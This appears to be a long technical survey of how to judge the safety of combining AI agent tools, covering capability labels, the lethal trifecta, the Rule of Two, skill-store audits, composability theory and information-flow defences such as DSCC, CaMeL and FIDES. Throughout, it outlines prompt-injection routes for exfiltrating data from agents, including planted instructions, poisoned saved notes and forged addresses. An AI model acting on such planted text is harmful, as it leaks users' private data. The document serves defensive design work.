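A capability label is a short statement of what a tool can do that matters for safety, such as "reads private data" or "sends data out". With labels, a reviewer studies each tool once, and a program identifies the dangerous combinations.

Suppose an agent has 33 tools, of which 10 read untrusted text such as web pages, 15 read private data and 8 send data out. Taking one tool from each group gives 10 × 15 × 8 = 1,200 sets of three that could leak data. A program that has the labels only needs to check whether each group contains at least one tool, without listing the sets. When the user adds a tool, the program adds its labels and checks again.

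Labelling saves much more work for a store. The 90,200 tools that Zha and colleagues gathered form about 120 trillion sets of three, but reviewers would label each tool only once. At ten minutes per tool, that would take a little over eight reviewer-years. If the store doubled in size, labelling would take twice as long, while the number of sets of three would grow eightfold.

A single yes-or-no condition is less helpful to someone deciding what to remove. Removing seven of the eight senders eliminates 1,050 of the 1,200 sets, but the condition still holds because one sender remains. It stops holding only when an administrator removes every tool in a group.

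### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The three groups in the example come from Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Willison warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources and can send information out. Vendors usually fix such leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they can't do this for people who combine tools from different sources. Willison advises those people to avoid giving an agent all three abilities.

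The label for sending data out also covers tools that can request a web address, load an image or show a link for the user to click, because each of these actions can pass on stolen data. A tool may need several labels. For example, a tool that reads email has access to private messages and brings in untrusted text, since anyone can email the user.

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an attacker might instead make an agent delete files or pay a false invoice. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third property from communicating to communicating or changing things. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta shows how an email assistant could drop any one of the three.

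| Property the assistant gives up | How it could work |
|---|---|
| A: processing untrustworthy inputs | It reads email only from trusted senders |
| B: access to sensitive systems or private data | It runs in a test environment without real data |
| C: changing state or communicating externally | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft |

An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as a person's approval. An agent's properties can also change during a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate and gain access to internal systems. The change has to be one-way, because any instruction planted in a web page is still in the text the model is working from.

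Meta describes the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs. The rule does not address an agent's mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in its answers. A design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta also expects that some useful agents will be hard to fit within the rule, such as those that work in the background with nobody available to ask.

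Critics objected that an agent with only properties A and C can still do harm. Meta's diagram had marked every pair of properties as safe, which Meta then changed to "lower risk". Property B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent without B should be unable to change anything important. This partly answers the objection and keeps the rule consistent, but it makes labelling harder. A tool that edits a company's public website reads nothing private, yet it needs the B label because the website is a sensitive system.

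Applying the rule to one session at a time leaves another gap, because files last longer than sessions. An agent could save text from a web page in one session and read it as the user's own notes in the next. Both sessions would appear to follow the rule, but any attacker's instruction in that text would reach an agent with access to private data and a way to send it out. A tool that reads those notes therefore needs the label for untrusted text too.

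The rule also applies to many useful agents, including any with the typical office tools for fetching web pages, reading files and using email. A company can narrow the warning by checking each agent separately. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* describes a program that labels a map of agents and tools, then searches it for paths with all three properties.

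In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) considered Meta's rule the best practical advice while no reliable defence existed. He cited *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study in which 14 researchers defeated 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts. The best models have since become much more resistant to prompt injection, so the rule may be stricter than they need, but a store can't know which model will use its tools.

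### Matching outputs to inputs

The Rule of Two assesses an agent as a whole and doesn't identify which tools could be combined in an attack. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels individual skills in more detail. An output label describes risky material that a skill can pass on, and an input label describes what a later skill could do with it. Nine rules define which pairings are dangerous.

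| What the first skill can output | What the second skill can do with it |
|---|---|
| Unchecked text from outside | Run it as a command, put it in the model's instructions, or use it as an input to a sensitive action |
| Pieces of program code | Run them, or put them in the model's instructions |
| Passwords or private data | Send them to an outside network, or put them in the model's instructions |
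| Manipulative text | Save it in lasting records or settings, or let it trigger a sensitive action |

The leaked contract fits the rule for private data and an outside network. SkillProbe assigns labels with fixed rules where possible and uses a language model for the rest. For example, a skill that contains only documents cannot get the label for running code. The model has to cite a passage of code or documentation for every vulnerability it finds.

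Guo and colleagues describe the work as proportional to the number of skills times the number of rules. For 2,500 skills and nine rules, that means 22,500 checks, compared with about 3.1 million pairs. This is correct for finding the skills that fit either half of a rule, but listing or testing every matching pair can take far longer. If 500 skills can output private data and 500 others can send data out, a rule against combining the two covers 250,000 pairs. A store can avoid listing them all by applying the rule only to the skills each user has.

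Labelling also makes the number of pairings someone has to judge depend on how many labels there are, rather than how many skills the store lists. SkillProbe's four outputs and six uses form 24 possible pairings, nine of which its rules treat as dangerous. Doubling both lists would give 96 pairings. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that SkillProbe can miss attacks that its rules don't describe.

### The audit of 2,500 ClawHub skills

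In March 2026, Guo and colleagues ran SkillProbe on the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub. Besides applying the pairing rules, SkillProbe looks for malicious code and compares each skill's documentation with its actual behavior. It approved 9.9% of the skills with no findings and 59.8% with minor ones. The other 30.4% received a "conditional" verdict, which means a person should review them.

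The paper concludes that over 90% of popular skills failed rigorous auditing, but that figure counts any minor finding as a failure. About 70% passed by SkillProbe's own verdicts. A person could review the 759 conditional skills in about 127 hours, at ten minutes each.

The verdicts depended heavily on the language model. The share of the 20 most popular skills rated conditional ranged from 5% with GPT-5.2-Codex to 45% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only one skill received that verdict with all eight models tested. Guo and colleagues did not test SkillProbe on skills with known risks, so its recall and false-alarm rate are unknown.

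In the same audit, 499 skills matched at least one of the nine rules. The researchers linked 75,373 pairs of these skills in a network, 61% of all possible pairs. Because the links connected the whole group, they concluded that combining any two of the skills could easily set off an attack.

The network doesn't support that conclusion, because its links join skills that share a type of risk. Two skills that can both send data out could have a link even if neither can supply the other with anything private. This method also produces large numbers of links automatically, since it links every pair of skills with the same risk. For "fact poisoning", in which a skill saves manipulative text as if it were true, the network has 28,441 links, exactly the number of pairs among 239 skills.

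The number of dangerous pairs among those 239 depends on how many can supply the text and how many can save it. There are 238 dangerous pairs if one supplies it and the other 238 save it, but 14,280 if 120 supply it and 119 save it. SkillProbe's output and input labels could provide this count, but the published network doesn't.

### Labels on IFTTT recipes

Researchers tried labelling user-made combinations long before stores for agent tools existed. IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", is a service that connects apps and household devices through recipes. Each recipe pairs a trigger with an action, such as posting to Twitter when a fitness tracker records 10,000 steps. Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), labelled 876 triggers and 470 actions. These could form 411,720 different recipes, of which users had published 19,323.

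Every trigger and action got a secrecy label showing who could learn of the event and an integrity label showing who could cause it. The secrecy labels ranged from private to public, with middle levels for people nearby and for a limited online audience. A recipe that publishes every new phone photo on Flickr breaks the secrecy rule, because a private trigger leads to a public action. A recipe that sets the user's phone wallpaper to the top photo on a Reddit forum breaks the integrity rule, because strangers can choose the picture.

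The labels flagged 49.9% of the recipes. Some items had several possible labels. A Google Drive folder, for example, may be private or shared. Only 37.0% of the recipes broke a rule under every possible label. The researchers then examined 200 flagged recipes by hand and judged just over a third of them harmless.

The labels performed worse on rules that people used in practice. Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues collected 743 rules from 28 users for *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (2020). Updated labels flagged 57% of the rules, but just over 3% of all the rules posed a realistic secrecy risk and 8.6% a serious integrity risk, so at most about one flagged rule in five deserved a warning. Many of the other flagged rules saved data to the owner's unshared files or emailed only the owner.

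Labels also went out of date quickly. When Cobb and colleagues collected the rules in 2018, the original labels covered only about 20% of them, because IFTTT had added so many triggers and actions. Four researchers spent just over six hours in meetings relabelling the 272 triggers and actions their participants used, or about five minutes of one person's time per item. At that rate, one reviewer working full time would need a little over four years to label 90,200 agent tools. Agent tools would probably take longer, since someone also has to check the code.

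### Who assigns the labels

Tool authors know their tools best, and MCP lets them add optional annotations. These indicate whether a tool only reads, can destroy something, has any further effect when a call is repeated, or deals with the outside world. No annotation indicates whether a tool reads private data, so a program could not use them to check for the trifecta even if every author filled them in.

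Most tools have no annotations. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those in the official registry that run on the user's machine and come from npm, a store for JavaScript packages. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. Each server had annotations on either all its tools or none, so a missing annotation reflects the author's habits more than the tool itself. A cautious host could treat every tool without annotations as dangerous, but that would include most tools.

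A store could instead have a language model assign labels from each tool's description, but this works only if the description is accurate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers and found that 9.93% did not match. Their program asks a model whether the description and code agree, separately asks it to look for disagreements, and has it settle any conflict between the answers.

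The most common of these mismatches was a description that promised more than the code could do, which might give a tool a label it doesn't need. Undeclared behaviour is more dangerous because a label based on the description would miss it. In one of the paper's illustrations, a tool that searches local files by name also uploads the search terms, so its label would leave out "sends data out". A developer can create such a gap without malice, for example by changing the code and forgetting to update the description. A small share of the servers accounted for most of the tools with mismatches, so a store could correct many of them by contacting relatively few developers.

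### What happens when a label is missing

A missing label matters more when few tools should have it. Suppose reviewers overlook each capability 10% of the time, independently of the others. If an agent has exactly one tool in each of the three trifecta groups, the check will miss the danger 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). If the groups have 10, 15 and 8 tools, the check fails only when reviewers overlook every tool in at least one group, and the chance of that is about one in 100 million.

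Removing the danger is much less reliable. If an administrator removes every tool labelled "sends data out", there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one of the eight senders was unlabelled and remains. The check would then find no problem, although the agent could still leak data. Reviewers should recheck the remaining tools after removing a labelled group.

A fuller record of each tool would help them do this. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) propose a Semantic MCP-BOM, modelled on the bill of materials that lists a program's components. It records whether a tool supplies protected data or can send data out, which of its inputs are risky, and what controls the server applies. For the web client in the contract example, it would list the destination address as a risky input and show whether the server accepts only approved addresses.

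Hao and Tan tested checks based on these records on six servers built for the test, looking for four kinds of developer mistake. The checks found all 12 mistakes but raised false alarms in 9 of the 12 cases without a mistake. Checks that used only a list of components or the input schemas found no mistakes. Six servers are too few to predict how the method would perform in a store.

The records are also used to calculate a risk score, which is a server's exposure multiplied by the share of that exposure that no control covers. Adding controls to a document server cut its score from 15.75 to 5.40, yet the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 25%. The test was small, so the rise may have been due to chance, but it is a reason to test an agent as well as score its tools. Hao and Tan note that labels can show a possible route for private data, but confirming that the data took it requires a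 record of actual calls.

### Tools that need every label

A shell runs any command it receives. It can read files, fetch web pages and send data, so it needs all three trifecta labels. An agent with an unrestricted shell therefore always meets the condition. If the agent with 33 tools also had a shell, removing all eight senders would no longer help. Coding agents usually come with a shell, so the check gives the same warning for nearly all of them and can't help a user choose between other tools.

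Other general tools cause similar trouble. A browser logged in to the user's accounts can read private pages, open untrusted ones and fill in forms. Cobb and colleagues similarly could not assess the harm from 52 IFTTT rules that started an automation on another service without knowing what that automation did. Their labels flagged 49 of the 52.

The labels become informative again if they describe a tool together with its restrictions. In one of Meta's examples, a research agent uses a browser with no saved logins and little access to private information, so it lacks property B. In another, a coding agent can run code on a company's internal systems but lacks property A, because it reads only material that has been filtered by author.

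A shell likewise loses the label "sends data out" if it runs on an isolated machine with no network connection and no other tool can pass on its output. The restriction has to be outside the shell's control, or an attacker's command could remove it. A store can't confirm how each user has set up the shell, so the administrator who installs it has to decide which labels still apply.

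## Rules under which safe parts make a safe whole

Labels make dangerous combinations easier to find, but a program still has to check each set of tools against them. Reviewers could skip that check if a rule for approving single tools guaranteed that any set of approved tools would be safe. Computer scientists call a property composable if a whole system has it whenever all its parts do. Some security properties are composable and others are not, often depending on how the parts connect.

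### Whether a permission can leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) represents a computer's permissions as a table. Each row is a user or running program, each column is something it might use, such as a file, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that item. Commands check whether the table contains certain rights and, if so, add or delete rights, rows or columns.

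In one of their examples, Sam creates a file called Data and gives Joe the right to read it. Only a file's owner can give out rights in this system, so Joe can't pass the right on. If a programmer later added a command that let any reader share a file, Joe could share Data with people Sam has never heard of. Sam would want to know about that before giving Joe access.

The general question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a right in a cell that did not have it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every permission system, which makes the question undecidable. Their proof uses the table to imitate an arbitrary computer program. Rows represent positions in the program's memory, rights represent the symbols stored there, and a particular right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. An algorithm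 that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any program will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Harrison and colleagues stressed that people can still prove a particular system safe. They gave an algorithm for deciding safety in systems where each command makes only one change, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the analysis of how hard that special case is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, but the main result still holds. Limiting the number of users and files also makes safety decidable, but the computation may take too long to be practical.

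The problem arises when an agent's tools can change permissions, for example by creating accounts, sharing folders or installing other tools. If no tool can do this, a reviewer can read the permissions from the table.

Researchers responded to the 1976 result with the take-grant model, a more restricted system that Snyder (1980) describes in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. The model has four fixed rules. Someone with the "take" right over another user or object can copy any right it holds, and someone with the "grant" right can give it any right of their own. Users can also create new objects and remove rights.

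Suppose Carl can read a file, and Ann's only right is to grant rights to Carl. Ann creates a folder that she can take rights from and grant rights to, and she gives Carl the right to grant rights to it. Carl then grants the folder the right to read the file, and Ann takes that right from the folder. Ann can now read the file, although she began with no right to take rights from Carl.

If everyone in the system can act, as Ann and Carl can, Ann can obtain a right whenever someone holds it and a chain of take or grant links connects that person to her. The direction of the links doesn't matter. Passive objects such as folders add conditions, but the test still runs in linear time, so doubling the number of users, objects and links roughly doubles the time it takes.

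The fixed rules that make this test fast also limit what an administrator can express. If Ann can grant Carl one of her rights, she can grant him all of them, so an administrator can't exempt one sensitive file. The test also assumes that everyone cooperates, which is reasonable for an agent's tools because a successful prompt injection can make the agent use any of them. Snyder also gives a test for whether a right can be stolen, meaning obtained without any original holder granting it to anyone, and a way to find the smallest number of users who would have to take part.

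### Secure systems that leak when connected

Permissions don't control what happens to data after someone reads it. In the contract example, the web client had no permission to open the file, but the agent passed it the text. Because of this limitation, researchers working on computers for classified data studied what an outsider could learn from a system's behaviour.

*Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives an example of two systems that each protect secret information until they are connected. System A receives secret messages and can also send them at any time. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", then "odd" or "even" to describe the total number of secret messages it has sent and received. The public learns nothing about the messages A received, because A could have changed the answer by sending one more message.

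System B works the same way, except that it stops when A signals it to. When the two are connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other, both count every message that passes between them, so those messages change both totals equally. If A outputs "odd" and B outputs "even", at least one secret message must have come from outside the pair, and the public has learned something that neither system would have revealed alone.

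The leak is possible because a secret message that reaches B just before "stop" changes what B announces, and B has no time to send another message to hide the change. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stronger property, restrictiveness, which B lacks. A secret input to a restrictive system must not affect anything the public can later see, even if a public input follows immediately. McCullough proved that restrictive systems remain restrictive when connected, so approving each part for this property is enough to approve the whole.

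Weaker properties survive some connections but not others. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) compared systems that run side by side, systems in which one feeds the next, and systems that feed data back to each other. Four of the secrecy properties McLean studied survive when one system feeds another with the same property, but only two of them, separability and noninference, are sure to survive feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that a related property, non-interference, survives connections without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it with feedback.

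Agents create feedback between tools almost by design. The model reads one tool's result, uses it in a call to another tool, and may then call the first again with what the second returned. A reviewer therefore can't rely on composition rules that hold only when data moves in one direction.

Separability still holds when parts are connected in a feedback loop because it requires secret and public activity to be completely independent. This requirement is too strict for many useful tasks. For example, an agent comparing a private contract with a public price list must produce a private answer that depends on public data, which separability forbids.

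McLean also points out that a system can lose these properties when a developer removes some of its possible behaviour. For example, if system A stopped sending secret messages of its own, "odd" or "even" would reveal whether it had received an odd number of secret messages. So a change that only removes features can still need a new review.

Government networks faced a related problem, because connecting computers that officials had approved individually could make an insecure network. Suppose one computer is secure enough to separate top-secret from secret data, and another to separate secret from confidential data. Perhaps neither is secure enough to separate top-secret from confidential data, but an attacker who breaks through both can move top-secret data to people cleared only for confidential data. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives an algorithm that searches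 a network for such paths. If the number of data classes is fixed and they form a single scale, its running time grows in proportion to the number of computers and links.

### Combining one policy per tool

A reviewer can check agent tools with similarly little effort by recording the right facts about each one. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), which requires a six-part policy for every tool and combines the policies when an agent requests a set of tools at the start of a session.

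| Part of the policy | What it records | How DSCC combines it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Whether each security control allows, restricts or denies an operation | Maximum: the strictest setting applies |
| Classification | The most sensitive data the tool handles: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted | Maximum: the highest level applies |
| Transmission ban | Whether the tool's data must stay inside the organisation | Maximum: one ban covers every tool |
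| Flow direction | Whether the tool sends data out, receives it or works only internally | One sending tool makes the whole set a sending set |
| Network zones | The parts of the network where the tool may run | Intersection: only shared zones remain |
| Session length | The longest time a session may last | Minimum: the shortest limit applies |

DSCC rejects a set of tools that has no shared zone. It also rejects a set that combines a sending tool with a transmission ban, with data classified as Confidential or higher, or with both data above Public and a control that denies transfers across the organisation's boundary. The default strict mode also requires all the tools to have the same classification, but a looser mode drops this requirement.

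Adding a tool can tighten the combined policy or leave it unchanged, but cannot loosen it. Adding a number to a list can't lower its maximum or raise its minimum, and intersecting a set of zones with another can't add a zone. For example, two tools with session limits of 48 and 24 hours have a combined limit of 24 hours. Adding a third tool with a four-hour limit reduces the combined limit to four hours, while adding one with a 48-hour limit leaves it at 24.

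A program can therefore check a new tool against the combined policy of the existing tools, provided it also records whether any of them sends data out. With 50 tools installed, this takes one comparison, while a pairwise check would take 50.

DSCC still has to check the set of tools, because adding an approved tool can turn an acceptable set into a forbidden one. A drawback of the guarantee is that no tool can undo a restriction. If an agent reads a Confidential document and a tool removes all the names and salaries from it, the same restrictions on sending still apply to the result.

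DSCC checks the whole set of tools at once because a reviewer who checks only pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose three tools may run in network zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. Every pair passes because the first two tools share zone B, the last two share C, and the first and last share A. But no zone is on all three lists, so the three tools together fail.

Schneider and colleagues describe zones as the only part of the policy that can make a set of tools break a rule when no pair in it does. Their rules appear to allow another way for this to happen in the looser mode. Suppose one tool handles only Public data and has a control that denies transfers across the boundary, a second handles only Public data and sends data out, and a third handles Internal data. If the second and third tools lack such a control, no pair breaks a rule, but all three together do. DSCC would still catch this, since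 it evaluates the complete set.

### Tracking what an agent has read

A policy lists the most sensitive data a tool might handle, but the agent may never touch such data. For example, a file reader cleared for Confidential documents might open only public ones. DSCC therefore also tracks the data the agent encounters during a session. Each document or database record has its own classification, and the session takes on the highest one encountered so far, so its classification never falls.

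In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries employees' salaries. The query succeeds because the database tool is cleared for Confidential data. From then on, the whole session counts as Confidential and is banned from sending data out. When the agent tries to upload a file to the cloud, DSCC blocks the upload and ends the session, even if the file contains no salaries.

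This session would never have started under the paper's catalogue of policies. The database tool is classified as Confidential and the upload tool sends data out, so both modes would block them at the outset. Both would also block the paper's harmless example, in which an agent analyses public data and posts a summary to the messaging service Slack. The examples show what run-time tracking could do alone, including permitting useful work that the initial check forbids.

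### How much the rules block

Schneider and colleagues tested the initial check on 32 tools governed by 16 policies. They wrote the policies and chose the tools themselves, modelling 22 of the tools on those of a commercial coding agent.

| Combinations | Number | Blocked in strict mode | Blocked in looser mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Sets of three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
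| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Sets of three tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

The rates for tools are lower because several tools can share a policy, and tools with the same policy always pass. In strict mode, the requirement that classifications match causes most of the blocking. The catalogue classes the shell as Restricted and the file reader as Confidential, so a coding agent could not have both. The looser mode allows that pair. Neither mode allows email with any tool under another policy, so an agent could not look something up in the company wiki and email the answer to a colleague.

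A company with different tools and classifications would get different rates. The counts also imply that every blocked set of three policies contained a blocked pair, so the zone problem never arose in this test.

The study did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under these rules. The percentages count every combination equally, although people will want a file reader and a web client together far more often than a VPN and an isolated laboratory. Both modes block the combination of file reader and web client in the contract example, which prevents the leak but also prevents the price comparison the user asked for.

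Schneider and colleagues argue that blocking too much is better than blocking too little, because a company can correct an overly strict policy but can't recover leaked data. This argument is good for a hospital's patient records but weaker for a company whose employees can switch to an unmonitored agent when the approved one refuses their work. They also suggest splitting long workflows into smaller sets of tools, which should help as long as files saved in one session keep their classification when another session opens them.

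### Tracking each piece of data: CaMeL and FIDES

DSCC gives the whole session one classification, so a single salary query affects every later upload. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, track pieces of data separately, so they can distinguish a file of salaries from a file of prices.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without reading any untrusted text. The quarantined model extracts information from web pages and emails but can't call tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a policy.

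In the contract example, the plan would be to read the contract, fetch the supplier's page, extract the prices and compare them. The planted line would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot add a step that sends the contract anywhere.

An attacker could still try to change the data used in a legitimate step. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting. Someone in the chat could plant a false address for Bob. CaMeL can block the email because the address came from an untrusted source, but the same policy also blocks it when the address is genuine.

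*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with comparable task performance. But when Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 of the tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, CaMeL completed only 49. It blocked at least 17 harmless tasks, including six of the 16 banking tasks. Another 22 failed because the model wrote a poor plan, and a stronger model would probably complete some of those.

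*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which keeps the usual agent loop, where one model chooses each call after seeing the previous results. FIDES labels every message and tool result to show whether it is confidential and whether it comes from a trusted source. Once the model reads an untrusted email, its later decisions count as untrusted too, and a policy can stop the model from sending email to an outside address.

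To avoid restricting the agent more than necessary, FIDES can store a tool's result in a variable, which the model can pass to another tool without seeing the contents. If the model needs information from the contents, a quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions. This works less well when the contents determine what to do next. For example, an agent asked to complete everything on a to-do list has to read the list before it can choose its tools.

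With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. When both had to obey the policies, it completed more tasks than a basic agent: 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. Without the policies, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3% compared with the basic agent, so these gains don't show that FIDES outperforms an unprotected agent.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a much higher cost. It enforced the FIDES policy with a different program, alongside a filter from AgentDojo that limits the agent to tools relevant to the request. It also tested its own policy, based on where each piece of data came from.

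| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tool filter alone | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Filter and data-origin policy | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Filter and FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The FIDES policy reduced performance by about 50 percentage points when there was no attack, and the data-origin policy reduced it by about 21. These results may understate what FIDES can do with its own methods for hiding data, but they show how much the choice of policy matters even when the tools and tasks stay the same.

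Newer systems are designed to recover some of the lost tasks. *APPA* (2026) gives an agent a plan for continuing after a block, and can continue the work in a separate branch. On one of its benchmarks, removing the recovery plans cut task completion to 35.0%, and removing the branches cut it to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so these features helped the agent complete tasks but weren't needed to stop the attacks. DSCC ends the session after a violation, which rules out this kind of recovery.

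*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a smaller loss for another method of limiting what an agent may do. Across 949 pairings of a task with an attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement and by 8.6 points in an interactive version.

Other successors extend the method to new settings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers groups of agents, where text planted in a database can pass from one agent to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a version of CaMeL that sends data from tools and trusted instructions through separate channels, so that one agent's data can't become another's instructions. *Flowsh* (2026) tracks data inside the shell, which a simple capability label can only describe as able to do anything.

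Formal proofs can strengthen these systems, but they don't remove the trade-off between protection and the tasks an agent can do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents an agent that runs on a formally verified interpreter, and identifies holes in CaMeL's defences. It also reports that some kinds of task were possible only with weaker protection. In this system, the programmer must state each such exception explicitly, so a reviewer can at least inspect it.

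### Harm that the rules allow

A correct method of combining policies gives wrong answers if the policies are wrong. Under DSCC, the developers of each tool write its policy. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that developers have a reason to make the policy as permissive as possible, and propose that a central security team set minimum requirements. *Flowsh* notes that complex sets of rules are hard to configure correctly, so writing detailed policies also risks mistakes.

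The designs also depend on some parts being trustworthy. Costa and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the tool descriptions, a strong assumption for tools from a public store. A company using FIDES would still need single-item review to look for malicious tools.

FIDES aims mainly to control explicit flows, in which data passes directly into a tool call. An observer may also learn something from the agent's choice of calls. If an agent orders from one supplier when a secret budget is above a certain amount and from another when it is below, the choice of supplier reveals something about the budget even if the order doesn't mention it. Systems A and B leaked information in a similarly indirect way.

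Some attacks use only actions that the task requires. In *Bounded Agents*, 14 of the remaining attacks (78%) used the same type of action as the user's legitimate request. If a user asks an agent to change a scheduled payment, a rule that permits changes to scheduled payments won't by itself stop an attacker from altering the amount. Likewise, CaMeL could keep the contract private but still leave the user with a bad comparison if the supplier's page gave a false price.

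Other harm comes from doing permitted things in the wrong order or leaving something undone. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent that responds to security alerts should confirm which computer is affected before disconnecting it, and should eventually close the incident ticket. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks such requirements against the agent's plan before any tool runs. In a test, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. That result was expected, because the researchers chose the requirements to show what CaMeL can't express, but the mistakes are realistic.

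CaMeLoT can check only requirements that someone has thought to write down. Suppose a company installs a backup tool that keeps the latest copy of each file and a clean-up tool that empties files nobody has opened for a year. If the clean-up runs first, the backup replaces the last good copy with an empty file. Both tools handle only internal data, nothing leaves the company, and no attacker is involved. To prevent the loss, a reviewer would have to know that the backup keeps only one copy and that the clean-up tool can empty the original.

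## Concentrating review on the items with the widest reach

No store can study every item closely enough to foresee a loss like the one from the backup and clean-up tools, but it can choose which items to study. Suppose a store lists 100,000 tools, the 1,000 most popular account for 80% of installations, and reviewers have time for 10,000 ten-minute reviews a year. Reviewing tools at random would cover about 10% of installations. Spending the same time on the 1,000 most popular tools would cover 80% and allow 100 minutes per tool.

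### How far a few npm packages reach

The best evidence of such concentration comes from the JavaScript store npm. A package often needs other packages to work, and these dependencies have dependencies of their own. npm installs them all automatically. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the dependencies among 676,539 packages, using records up to April 2018. The packages had 199,327 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions.

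Anyone who installed an average package trusted 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Between 2011 and 2018, the average number of direct dependencies rose from 1.3 to 2.8, while the number of indirect dependencies grew much faster. The number of maintainers behind an average package almost doubled in the last three years of the study. Each package ran with the full permissions of the application that used it.

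An average npm package reached about 230 others, while each of the top five reached more than 134,000. Twenty maintainers together reached over half of npm. The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391 in 2018.

Zimmermann and colleagues then simulated vetting the most influential packages or people first, and counted how many unvetted ones a user would still be trusting in an average installation.

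| What npm vets | Number vetted | Effect on an average installation |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | 140 | Half as many unvetted maintainers |
| Maintainers | 600 | Fewer than five unvetted maintainers |
| Packages | 300 | Half as many unvetted packages |
| Packages | 1,500 | A tenth as many unvetted packages |
| Packages | 4,000 | One twenty-fifth as many unvetted packages |

Vetting 1,500 packages, or 0.2% of the store, would achieve a lot for the effort, but it would still leave about eight unvetted packages in an average installation, and an attacker needs only one. The simulation also assumes that vetting never fails. Keeping the vetting up to date would take a lot of work, because one new release of each of the top 400 packages adds up to over 100,000 changed lines, which would take over 250 hours to read at 400 lines an hour.

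npm had grown to over 3.5 million packages by July 2025, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025). Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, counted an average of 83.7 dependencies for 50 popular npm packages, compared with 28.8 for Rust packages and 10.2 for Python packages on PyPI. The npm figure includes packages that only developers need, so it doesn't show how much the earlier average of 79 has changed.

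*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) describes a newer simulation, covering 1.57 million npm packages. It assumes that an attacker takes over one of the 1,000 most influential packages and publishes a malicious update, which would affect 1.93% of npm downloads on average. In the simulated defense, the maintainers of a few chosen packages fix the exact version of each dependency and audit every update before accepting it.

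| Packages that audit updates | Reduction in risk under npm's current rules | Reduction if packages could also fix indirect dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

These results are optimistic, since He and colleagues assume that auditors work instantly and catch every malicious update. But the columns show that changing npm's rules would do more than increasing the number of auditing packages from 20 to 100, although auditors would have more code to read.

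Impact in PyPI is similarly concentrated. In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) simulated changes in how well developers maintain each of 718,750 PyPI packages and multiplied each change by the number of packages it would affect. 730 packages, or 0.10%, accounted for about 80% of the total impact. The model measures maintenance rather than malicious code, but a malicious update would spread through the same dependencies.

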